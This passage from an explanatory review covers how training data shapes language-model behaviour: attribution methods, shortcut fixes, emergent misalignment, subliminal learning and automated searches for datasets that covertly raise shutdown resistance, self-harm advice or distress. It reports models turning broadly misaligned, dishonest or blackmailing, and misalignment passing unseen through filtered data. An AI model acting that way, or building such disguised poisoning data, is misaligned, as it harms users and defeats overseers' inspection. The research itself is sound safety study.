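| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 | 0.127 | 17.8 | 23.0 |

Toxicity fell by a factor of four to more than five on this measure. The share of prompts with at least one clearly toxic completion fell by a factor of seven to ten. But perplexity rose more in larger models. It rose 29% for Llama, more than it did for the smallest model after half the documents were dropped. The researchers attributed this to the small amount of training data. Using the same penalty for a shorter period after ordinary training raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and still reduced the average toxicity score by a factor of three to five. Subtler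 toxicity, such as stereotypes in polite language, fell by a factor of only 2.2 to 2.4 on Pythia-1B.

Better attribution should not get all the credit for the improvement. IF-Guide selects text more precisely, but it also intervenes more strongly by training the model against toxic words, which should make the model less toxic whether or not those words caused the problem. Simple filtering also did better than the original influence scores. When the researchers replaced the documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged, toxicity on Pythia-160M fell by 39% and perplexity did not rise. The same classifier scored the results, which favors the filter, but filtering is still a baseline that an influence method should have to beat, given that the method needs gradients for a billion tokens.

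Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on one high-end chip. Using Pythia-160M and some shortcuts reduces this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens selected with Pythia-160M worked about as well for training the larger models.

### Five claims that need different evidence

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates five claims that people tend to conflate when they report attribution results, each of which needs its own evidence.

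| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These examples contributed to the behaviour | Attribution scores for a stated output and a stated change to the data | Whether the examples would be useful in later training |
| A certain property explains why they contributed | Reading the examples and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
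| The relationship predicts new cases | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | Whether changing the data would have the expected effect |
| Changing the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures its effects on other abilities | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's calculations in a certain way | A separately tested account that connects the data, the internals and the behaviour | Which data to choose next |

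The "stated change" in the first row matters because removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing it can have quite different effects. A document's value also depends on when the model sees it. A text that taught a model basic arithmetic may be worthless once the model has learned arithmetic, so a high score for past influence is a poor reason to add similar text.

The claims do not have to come in this order. Developers can show that a data change helps without knowing why, as Coalson and colleagues largely did. Their retrained models are good evidence that penalising the selected tokens reduces toxicity. They also examined the models' internals and found that the layers of the IF-Guide model gave toxic words very little probability, which supports a limited version of the last claim. The evidence that the selected tokens have some general property that makes models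 toxic is much weaker, because every model trained from scratch used the same billion tokens of web text. Matlin and colleagues therefore want to see the selection rule tested on new text against a token classifier that needs little compute, with both methods given the same total amount.

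## Changing the data and the model in light of the findings

If one kind of training example causes an unwanted behaviour, changing those examples and retraining should reduce it. This tests the explanation and, if it works, also corrects the model. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) followed faults in language models from an odd answer to a changed dataset.

The researchers studied post-training data. Each dataset has a purpose, such as teaching the model to write code or refuse dangerous requests. But its prompts may also share a format or vocabulary unrelated to that purpose, and a model can learn to react to those instead. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers tried about sixty wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku said no every time to "Is it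 correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

### Searching for the fault and its source

Their search tool, SURF, needs only a model's answers. It starts from a large list of short prompt descriptions, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model wrote these descriptions after reading the prompts in Tülu 3's training data.

1. The researcher describes a fault, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right.
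2. The program draws up to five descriptions at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
3. The tested model answers each prompt, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. It gives each description a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that it fits.
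5. In the next round, it draws descriptions in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the kept prompts score 90, 80 and 40. If "asks about an inventor" fits the first two and "is in Russian" fits only the third, their weights are 170 and 40, so the next round will draw "asks about an inventor" about four times as often. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, so the researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel.

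The researchers found misplaced behaviour in every model they tested with SURF. Of the 75 best prompts from each search, 52% made Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, compared with 9% for the larger Opus 4.5. Because the search selected prompts that cause failures, these percentages are a poor guide to how often these faults occur in everyday use. But most faults still appeared in tens of percent of the answers when the researchers reworded the best prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version.

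A second tool, TURF, looks for the source of a fault in the training data. A language model first writes ten descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer, and a program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. Given a faulty answer, TURF then works as follows:

1. One reader model describes the answer without knowing what is wrong with it. A second, which does know, picks the descriptions most responsible for the fault. A single reader that did both jobs tended just to restate the fault.
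2. The program finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that led to those answers and counts how many fall in each cluster.
4. The suspected trigger is the feature of the faulty prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

The count ignores how common a feature is in the full data. If half of all training prompts were about technical subjects, that feature would score about 500 out of 1,000 for almost any fault. TURF's answer is therefore best treated as a guess to test.

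### What Tülu 3 learned by accident

TURF needs the training data, so the researchers used it on the open model Tülu 3. For some faults, a simple keyword search was enough.

| What Tülu 3 did | What its training data contained |
|---|---|
| Wrote code in reply to language questions phrased in formal words | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| Said that other companies' models came from its own maker | 220 prompts about its own identity |
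| Denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod | About 250 prompts rejecting false inventions, such as James Watt's aeroplane |
| Refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13 | Several refusals to give technical details of that phone |
| Answered simple questions with a short story | Many examples of the same odd behaviour |

The last fault comes from plainly bad data, but the others mostly do not. Someone who read all 250 prompts would find every answer correct, since James Watt, for example, did not invent the aeroplane. But the data had too few questions of the same form that named the real inventor, so the model learned to answer "When did X invent Y?" with a denial.

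Such habits can also distort test scores. One mathematics dataset made up 6.8% of Tülu 3's supervised training data, and 65% of its answers used sympy, a program for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it sometimes invents the program's output. In that dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell.

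They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

### Retraining without the suspected examples

These tests show which features of a prompt trigger a fault. To find out whether particular training examples caused it, the researchers had to retrain. For the inventions, they trained several models, varying the number of prompts about false inventions and the number of new prompts about true inventions, which had correct answers. Either removing false cases or adding true ones made the models less likely to reject true facts. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, as intended.

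The 250 prompts belong to a dataset of about 11,000 that teaches the model to push back against users. When the researchers left out the whole dataset, the general rate of wrongful denials also fell. The fault therefore came partly from the 250 prompts and partly from examples in other formats.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on a harmless behavior. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 of its training examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it. When the researchers mixed examples with and without the phrase, models used it more often as the share of examples containing it increased.

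The explanations for the code and identity faults have not been tested this way, so they are plausible but less certain. The study also covers only single questions and answers. Adding a system prompt, the standing instructions that many products place before a conversation, greatly reduced the faults in Anthropic's models. In Tülu 3, wrongful denials became less common even when the model was first shown examples of them, probably because the training prompts had come with nothing before them. Longer conversations could have different faults that the study would not find.

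The tracing is also limited to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Tülu 3 then went through two more stages, which strengthened some of its accidental habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern. The retrained models did not go through every stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2026) found that better scores after supervised training do not reliably lead to better results after reinforcement learning. Developers therefore need to check a correction again after the last stage.

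### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Developers who find bad examples can remove them, correct their labels or answers, add examples that balance them, or change how much each example counts. Removal is the simplest option. It worked for the inventions, but it sometimes has almost no effect.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that when Gemini models summarise documents dated 2026, their output sometimes expresses doubt that it is 2026. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not been post-trained on 10,000 prompts from the data of Olmo 3, an open model. The resulting model often expressed the same doubt when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the training answers, but largely did not when the researchers used the original answers, which came from other developers' models.

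A reader model then picked out the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts from the Gemini version had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with the original ones removed the behaviour. The same happened with blackmail in an artificial test scenario, where the relevant prompts were 540 whose answers involved role-play.

This is probably because removing an example only takes away a demonstration of the bad behaviour, while replacing its answer also demonstrates an alternative. If the remaining answers come from a model with the same tendency, the model being trained may still learn the behaviour from milder signs of it in those answers. The invention fault depended on a narrow type of question, so removing those examples left less for the model to learn it from.

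Replacing answers could fix one habit but introduce another. In these experiments, changing the model that wrote the answers tended to move the trained model's behaviour in the same direction.

Developers can also keep the data and change what the model learns from it, as IF-Guide did by penalising toxic words. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that finds an unintended feature shared by the training examples, without anyone labelling it, and then prevents training from making the model rely on it more.

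### Giving more weight to the mistakes

A model's mistakes can guide a correction even if nobody has explained them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes a model makes on its own training data:

1. Train a model for T passes through the data, few enough that it can't memorise the examples.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. Call this set E.
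3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model on the new set.

Making copies has the same effect as minimising

λ · Σ (loss on examples in E) + Σ (loss on all other examples).

The method works if the first model learns a shortcut early, because its mistakes will then be mostly examples that break the shortcut. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training photographs but 19.1% of E. E contained 87.5% of these waterbirds, and therefore about 5.5% of the whole training set. If λ were 20, the share of waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% to about 10%.

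The researchers measured accuracy on the group of examples where the ordinary model or its replacement did worst, as well as on average.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Average, ordinary training | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
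| Does one sentence follow from another? | Words like "never" | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Is a comment toxic? | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

The gains are large for such a simple method, though it lowers average accuracy somewhat. They seem to come from changing the balance between groups rather than from which individual mistakes are copied. Replacing every bird photograph in E with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy on the worst group by less than a percentage point. A likely weakness is that E will also include mislabelled examples, and copying those gives the wrong labels more weight.

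Someone has to choose T and λ for this method. Liu and colleagues chose them by accuracy on the worst group in held-out data, which requires knowing the shortcut and labelling the groups. When they used average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group was 62.5% for birds and 40.6% for hair colour, lower than with ordinary training.

A recent rerun in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) obtained 80.6% on birds but only 49.8% on hair colour, where ordinary training obtained 44.8%. Alavi used the same optimiser for every method and always took the model from the last training pass, which may explain much of the gap between 49.8% and the original 81.1%.

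### Generating corrections from mistakes

If the data has too few examples that break a shortcut, developers can make more. Alavi describes a way to do this for images that starts from the model's mistakes:

1. For each class, compare held-out images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about with training images that it classifies correctly and confidently.
2. Have a reader model caption both sets, and turn the differences into suspected shortcuts, such as a forest background.
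3. Edit images to add or remove each suspected feature without changing the label. Have another model check that the edit left the main object intact.
4. Keep the suspects whose edits change the classifier's confidence more than irrelevant edits do.
5. Check a sample of the accepted edits, drop any type that often changes the main object, and retrain on the rest.

On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.1% to 93.5% when the program could use the exact background swaps that came with the test, but only to 80.0% when an image generator had to make the edits. Making the edits was harder than finding the shortcut. Across the bird and car tests, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the check actually changed the type of background.

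Training on edited images can harm a model if the edits damage the main object. Alavi tested this on bird photographs in which a model could rely on two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. After training on edits that varied only the background, the model scored 93.4% on its worst group. When 5% of the edited images contained a bird of the other class but kept the old label, the score fell to 63.4%. A model trained on edits to both the background and the watermark was less sensitive to such errors.

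The evidence from language tasks is weaker. Alavi trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. Models with ordinary training scored 59.0%. Adding rewritten sentences of the kinds suggested by the model's mistakes raised this to 62.8%, but using all 12 available kinds of rewriting, without looking at the mistakes, gave 64.7%. Studying the mistakes had identified only features of style. A team that can vary every feature it suspects may not need to work out which ones the model relies on.

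### What Anthropic gave up to reduce dishonesty

Removing data from a commercial model's training can also remove something useful. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting other AI agents that try to exploit it. The company later found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out when training Opus 4.8.

One drawback appears in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

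| Model | Final balance at high effort | Final balance at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviour it had seen in other recent models. But Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals, and its balance was 27% lower at high effort and 73% lower at maximum effort.

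The two models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic published no ablation comparing two versions of one model that differed only in this training. The balances therefore can't show how much of the loss, or of the improvement in honesty, came from dropping the training. Still, removing it completely was a blunt correction, because resisting scams and negotiating well are legitimate skills. Anthropic says it is now developing training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest.

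### When one shortcut replaces another

Correcting one shortcut can make another more harmful. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of pictures called UrbanCars to measure this. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

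The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when one or both of these clues point to the wrong answer. The baseline is each model's accuracy on pictures with the same mix of clues as the training data.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
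| Just Train Twice, first model trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Resampling to balance the objects | 60.2 | None | 62.4 |

Just Train Twice reduced one weakness and increased the other, and one extra training pass was enough to reverse which weakness shrank and which grew. After one pass, an ordinary model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so its mistakes mainly exposed the background shortcut. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Balancing the objects removed the object shortcut but made the drop in accuracy on misleading backgrounds 3.9 times as large as with ordinary training.

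Alavi uses a simple model to explain how this can happen even if the model relies on the background no more than before. Each feature has a fixed strength, which is added to a total if the feature supports the right answer and subtracted if it supports the wrong one. The model is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.

| Picture | Total with both shortcuts | Total without the object shortcut |
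|---|---|---|
| Both clues helpful | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the object misleading | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the background misleading | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both misleading | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

When only the background was misleading, the model used to classify the picture correctly because the object outweighed the background. Once the object has no influence, the model gets these pictures wrong, although the total for the worst case still rises from −3 to −1. The rule also predicts that a misleading background will then do the same damage whatever the object is. This fits the last row of the UrbanCars results, where the two drops are 60.2 and 62.4 points.

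Alavi saw the same effect on the bird photographs with two shortcuts. Correcting only the background shortcut raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting only the watermark shortcut raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Correcting both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A partial correction can therefore be worthwhile overall and still harm people whose examples the model used to classify correctly.

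To notice such harm, a developer has to test every combination of the known shortcuts, not just the shortcut being corrected. Li and colleagues also found a method that reduced both UrbanCars shortcuts, leaving drops of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method trains separate final layers on pictures with different features altered, so someone has to know which features to alter. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), tests of corrections mostly check only known shortcuts, so a model that now relies on an unknown one can pass.

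### When held-out examples stop being a check

Testing a corrected model only on the mistakes that prompted the correction gives misleading results. Suppose a model always gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 200. It makes about 100 mistakes. If the developers ask it those 100 questions again without changing anything, it will get about 50 right, as if they had fixed half of the mistakes. It will also get about 50 questions wrong that it got right before, but the developers will see this only if they repeat the whole test.

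Using the whole held-out set repeatedly causes a subtler problem. If developers compare several versions of a model and keep the best, they partly select for luck. Suppose every version is really 80% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated. The score of the winner will then be too high by about

m · √(0.8 × 0.2 / n),

where n is the number of held-out examples and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal values as there are versions. For 20 versions, m is 1.87, and for 100 versions it is 2.51.

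| Held-out examples | Excess for the best of 20 versions | Excess for the best of 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

Versions of one model share many mistakes, so the real excess is usually smaller than the table shows. But the table leaves out the more direct harm done when developers read the mistakes and write training examples to match them.

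A small held-out set can also lead developers to choose a worse model. Liu and colleagues used held-out bird photographs to choose the settings for Just Train Twice. When they used a tenth of the photographs, or 119, accuracy on the worst group in the final test was 86.9%, as good as with the full set. When they used a twentieth, or about 60, it was 76.0%. With so few photographs, the smallest of the four groups had at most 15, so classifying one more correctly by chance would have raised that group's accuracy by nearly seven points or more.

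Explanations can also pass a test by luck or because the test is poorly designed. Alavi's first test of suspected shortcuts also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, edits that swapped one background for another of the same type. The test used images on which the classifier was unusually confident or unsure, so almost any large edit changed its confidence. When Alavi instead compared each edit with a placebo of the same kind, the test confirmed none of the placebos.

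The usual protection is to divide the held-out data into three parts. Developers can read the mistakes in one part, choose between versions with another, and use the last only to test the finished model. For a fault like Tülu 3's, the last part should include new questions about both true and false inventions, along with ordinary questions that might reveal side effects. If someone reads the mistakes in the last part and changes the model in response, the next version needs new test data. Alavi applies the same rule to generated edits, requiring that any guarantee about the finished model rest on data and checked edits that were not used to find the shortcuts.

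## When reading the training data fails to predict what is learned

Tülu 3 picked up its accidental habits from patterns that anyone could see in the data once a search had found them. Since 2025, researchers have found side effects that are much harder to trace to the data. In these cases, training a language model on one narrow subject changed its behaviour on others. This raises the question of whether someone who read every training example could predict the finished model's behaviour.

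### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with code containing a security weakness that no comment mentioned. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

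A reader who looked only at the answers could not have predicted the broad misalignment, because it also depended on the requests. When Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it, for example for educational purposes, the model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the apparent intent behind an answer affects what the model learns, since someone who slips a weakness into another person's code seems malicious. A careful reader might have thought of this, but would have had little reason to prefer it to other guesses, such as that the model would become careless. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they also did not show the same broad misalignment.

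What a model learns depends on the form of its training data as well as the meaning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote training examples in a different format while keeping their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that the effect came largely from a difference in answer length, which someone reading for meaning would be unlikely to measure. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

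Li and colleagues argue that the effect is nevertheless predictable. They ran 822 test prompts through each model before the harmful training and used its intermediate values to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. After training, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. The method predicts which prompts will get harmful answers from a model that has become misaligned, which is easier than predicting whether a dataset will cause misalignment.

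Some side effects of training are harmless. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Betley and other researchers that training a model on outdated bird names made it behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. This makes sense in hindsight because the names come from the past, but someone reading the data could just as easily expect the model to learn only some old bird names. Such effects also don't always recur when researchers train on the same data again.

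### Preferences passed on through numbers

Insecure code and old bird names at least give a reader something to notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, removed even that. They first described the effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls.
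2. They had it continue short lists of numbers, and collected 30,000 answers.
3. A program discarded every answer that broke the required format, which left only numbers and punctuation. From the rest, they drew 10,000 at random.
4. They fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these answers without mentioning owls.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

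The student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher with no stated preference caused no comparable shift.

Misalignment can pass from one model to another in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after being trained on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed any that were wrong or seemed misaligned. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

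Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits by reading the data. They inspected the most common outputs by hand and asked a language model to classify the examples. They also put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would adopt the traits without training. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Someone gives the teacher a preference for owls by raising a to 1, so the teacher writes 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to write 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each to 0.5, which gives the student a preference for owls of 0.5. Someone reading the data would see only the number 1, because the link between that number and owls is in the model.

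Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the student learns by minimising squared error, the argument goes as follows:

1. Teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes a small training step on some loss with gradient g, which changes its weights by −εg.
2. Its outputs on any other inputs then change by about −εJg, where J is the table of how much each output changes with each weight.
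3. A small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by −ηεJᵀJg, where η is the size of the step.
4. To a close approximation, this changes the teacher's original loss by gᵀ(−ηεJᵀJg) = −ηε‖Jg‖², which is never positive.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, whatever inputs it trains on. The proof covers one small step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be after many steps on sampled text. It explains why the two models need the same starting point. In another model, the preference for owls might depend on a third weight that has no effect on numbers, and training on the same data would then leave that weight unchanged. In the experiments, traits did not pass reliably between different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point.

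Hadley and Gultepe (2026) give further evidence in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the signal has no readable meaning. They added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student before the experiment. If the numbers carried hidden associations with animals, the noise should have weakened the effect, but it made the effect 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another.

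Even someone who knows the teacher's trait may test the student for the wrong thing. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of the student answering "green" by a larger factor than the probability of it answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's answer alone would often miss the largest change. The teacher's answer still gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with the 3% expected by chance.

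### Whether subliminal learning is an artefact

Most experiments with open models use a cheap method of fine-tuning called LoRA. It leaves each table of original weights W₀ unchanged and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a table with r columns and A is a table with r rows, where r is called the rank. The number α sets the size of the addition. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

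In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, one student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% without one. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA's settings.

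*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank separately, and the effect was then strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that favored cats, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples.

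They explain this by saying that restricted training tends to find simple solutions. A student with many adjustable weights and little data can memorise the lists of numbers, but with few adjustable weights or a lot of data, imitating whatever made the teacher's numbers unusual is simpler. They chose each learning rate for the strongest effect, so their figures show how strong the effect can get, not its usual strength.

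Another experiment counts against the claim that LoRA is the cause. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students of a teacher that preferred cats, fully fine-tuned without LoRA, generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did. Results with LoRA also conflict with each other. Hadley and Gultepe obtained preferences close to 100% with LoRA in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found no effect.

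Subliminal learning is therefore real and doesn't require LoRA, but the warning about fragility still holds. Feng and colleagues tested students under the same system prompt they used in training, so their results don't address the finding about wolves. How the trait passes from teacher to student is also unsettled. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a fixed addition to its intermediate values that imitates the teacher's bias. Hadley and Gultepe saw this only when they had created the teacher's bias with such an addition, not with a system prompt.

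The gap between 87% and 3% is the most important result for someone reading the data. The same examples can have a strong side effect or almost none, depending on how developers train on them, so even a careful reader can't predict which will happen without knowing the training method.

### Searching for data with surprising side effects

Researchers found most of these cases by accident or built them by hand, so it was hard to tell how unusual they were. Ye and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search. They chose eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and writing as if in the nineteenth century. For each one, they looked for datasets that met three criteria:

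1. **Elicitation.** Training on the data makes a model show the behaviour more often. A judge model gives each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and the average must be above the 95% interval for the untrained model.
2. **Naturalness.** The data looks like ordinary post-training data. A judge model compares two datasets at a time, and the results give each dataset a rating like a chess player's.
3. **Surprisingness.** Reader models fail to predict the behaviour from the data. In one version of the test, three GPT-5.6 models each choose from a list of behaviours, and the score is the share that choose wrongly. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 makes four guesses without a list.

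These criteria conflict, because the easiest way to teach a behaviour is to demonstrate it, and demonstrations are easy to spot.

Each candidate dataset had about 150 prompts and answers. The researchers tested it by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. One of their search methods imitates evolution. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, turns them into data, and makes small changes to the most successful descriptions. Success is measured by

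fitness = (average disguise)^0.8 × (average elicitation)^0.2,

where disguise combines naturalness and surprisingness. A dataset with a disguise of 0.9 and an elicitation of 0.1 scores 0.58, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.50. The search therefore prefers a weak effect that is well hidden to a strong one that is easier to see.

A second method trains a model to rewrite the answers in real post-training data. The reward for each rewritten example depends on how much one training step on that example would raise the probability of answers that show the behaviour relative to neutral ones, which is close to what an influence function estimates. The remaining two methods come from research on subliminal learning. In one, a teacher model with the trait answers ordinary prompts, and filters remove any answer that hints at the trait. In the other, a program selects existing answers that become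 more probable when the teacher has the trait.

A search can produce datasets that score well only with the judges it used, so Ye and colleagues searched with a smaller judge, Gemma 4 31B, and rechecked the results with stronger ones. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still increased the target behaviour, with at least 517 for each behaviour. Many looked as natural as real data from Tülu 3. The prompts in one of these are everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

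For 20% of the collection, all three GPT-5.6 models chose the wrong behaviour. In 19% of cases, none of Claude Opus 4.8's four free guesses matched.

The strong judges re-marked saved answers from the original training run, so a dataset could pass both stages because of one lucky run. The researchers acknowledge that some effects disappear on retraining and that many are modest. But they also trained five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five, which luck can't explain. The figure was 53% for the most surprising datasets and 84% for those that the reader models found easy to predict.

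A more serious problem is that the researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, and almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. For example, they believe their datasets make the model more willing to discuss being shut down instead of giving standard disclaimers. If ordinary data has the same effect, some of these side effects come from fine-tuning in general and not from anything hidden in the examples.

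### How well people and reader models predict the effects

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets, eight for each of eight behaviours. Participants saw ten examples from a dataset, could open all 150, and chose one behaviour. Excluding four people who failed an attention check left 168 predictions. Ye and colleagues then found that many datasets cause more than one behaviour, so they counted any behaviour that a dataset causes as correct. This raised the score for random guessing from 12.5% to 50%.

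| Way of answering | Chose any behaviour the data causes | Chose the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The second row follows because 67% of the datasets make a model resist shutdown more often. Always giving that answer, without reading anything, would have worked about as well as the researchers' predictions. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% also comes from this answer, which it usually gave when it missed the target. The last column is therefore the better measure, and it shows that people got a little information from the data and GPT-5.6 Sol got much more.

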